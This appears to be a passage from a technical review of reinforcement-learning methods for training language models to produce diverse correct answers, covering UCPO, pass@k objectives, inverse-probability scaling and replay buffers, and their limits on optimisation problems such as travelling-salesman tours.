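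The weak results for UCPO and the rare-mode bonus don't show that these methods fail elsewhere. If all the correct answers in a group share one mode, UCPO has no other mode to favour, and plain Dr.GRPO reached that state quickly in these tasks. The bonus was also small. If one mode makes up 99% of past successes and another makes up 1%, the rare one gets an extra advantage of about 0.09, compared with an ordinary advantage of 0.5 when half the group is correct. d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't tune the competing methods for ModeBench. Its answers are also short, while Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on long mathematical solutions.

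Replay's own designers ran this comparison, so it is an independent test of UCPO, GAPO and SetPO but not of replay. The results above for F-GRPO and IPS-GRPO also come from the designers of those methods. The training results for UCPO, F-GRPO and replay come from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### When solutions differ in quality

Most of these methods treat all correct answers as equally good, which can hurt in optimisation problems. In the picture tests by Li and colleagues, both pass@k methods gave at least as many valid answers as GRPO, but their quality ratios were 3.6 and 5.1 points lower. If the training counted any valid answer as a success, it did not reward the model for finding a better one. The scores also cover only one answer per problem. Pass@k training aims to improve a set of answers, so best-of-k quality would have been a fairer test.

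Training can also reward the quality of a set directly. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) defines an objective for any measure of how useful k answers are, but focuses on pass@k. For example, the measure could be best-of-k quality, and a group could contain one tour worth 1, five copies of a tour worth 0.8 and two invalid answers. Removing the best tour would lower the group's score by 0.2, while removing one of the copies would change nothing. Only the best tour would therefore earn credit for improving the set, however many copies of the worse tour the model produced.

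In theory, inverse-probability scaling can spread probability over too many solutions, because the resulting policy produces each one in proportion to its reward. If one tour has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.5, the policy produces the best tour only 0.2% of the time. Raising the rewards to a high power before scaling them would shift probability towards the best tours.

Replay would also need to change for optimisation problems. It stores the first 16 solutions found and never removes any, so on a travelling salesman problem it would keep training the model on tours found early on, when the model was probably at its worst. It could instead replace long tours with shorter ones and train only on those within, say, 5% of the shortest found so far.
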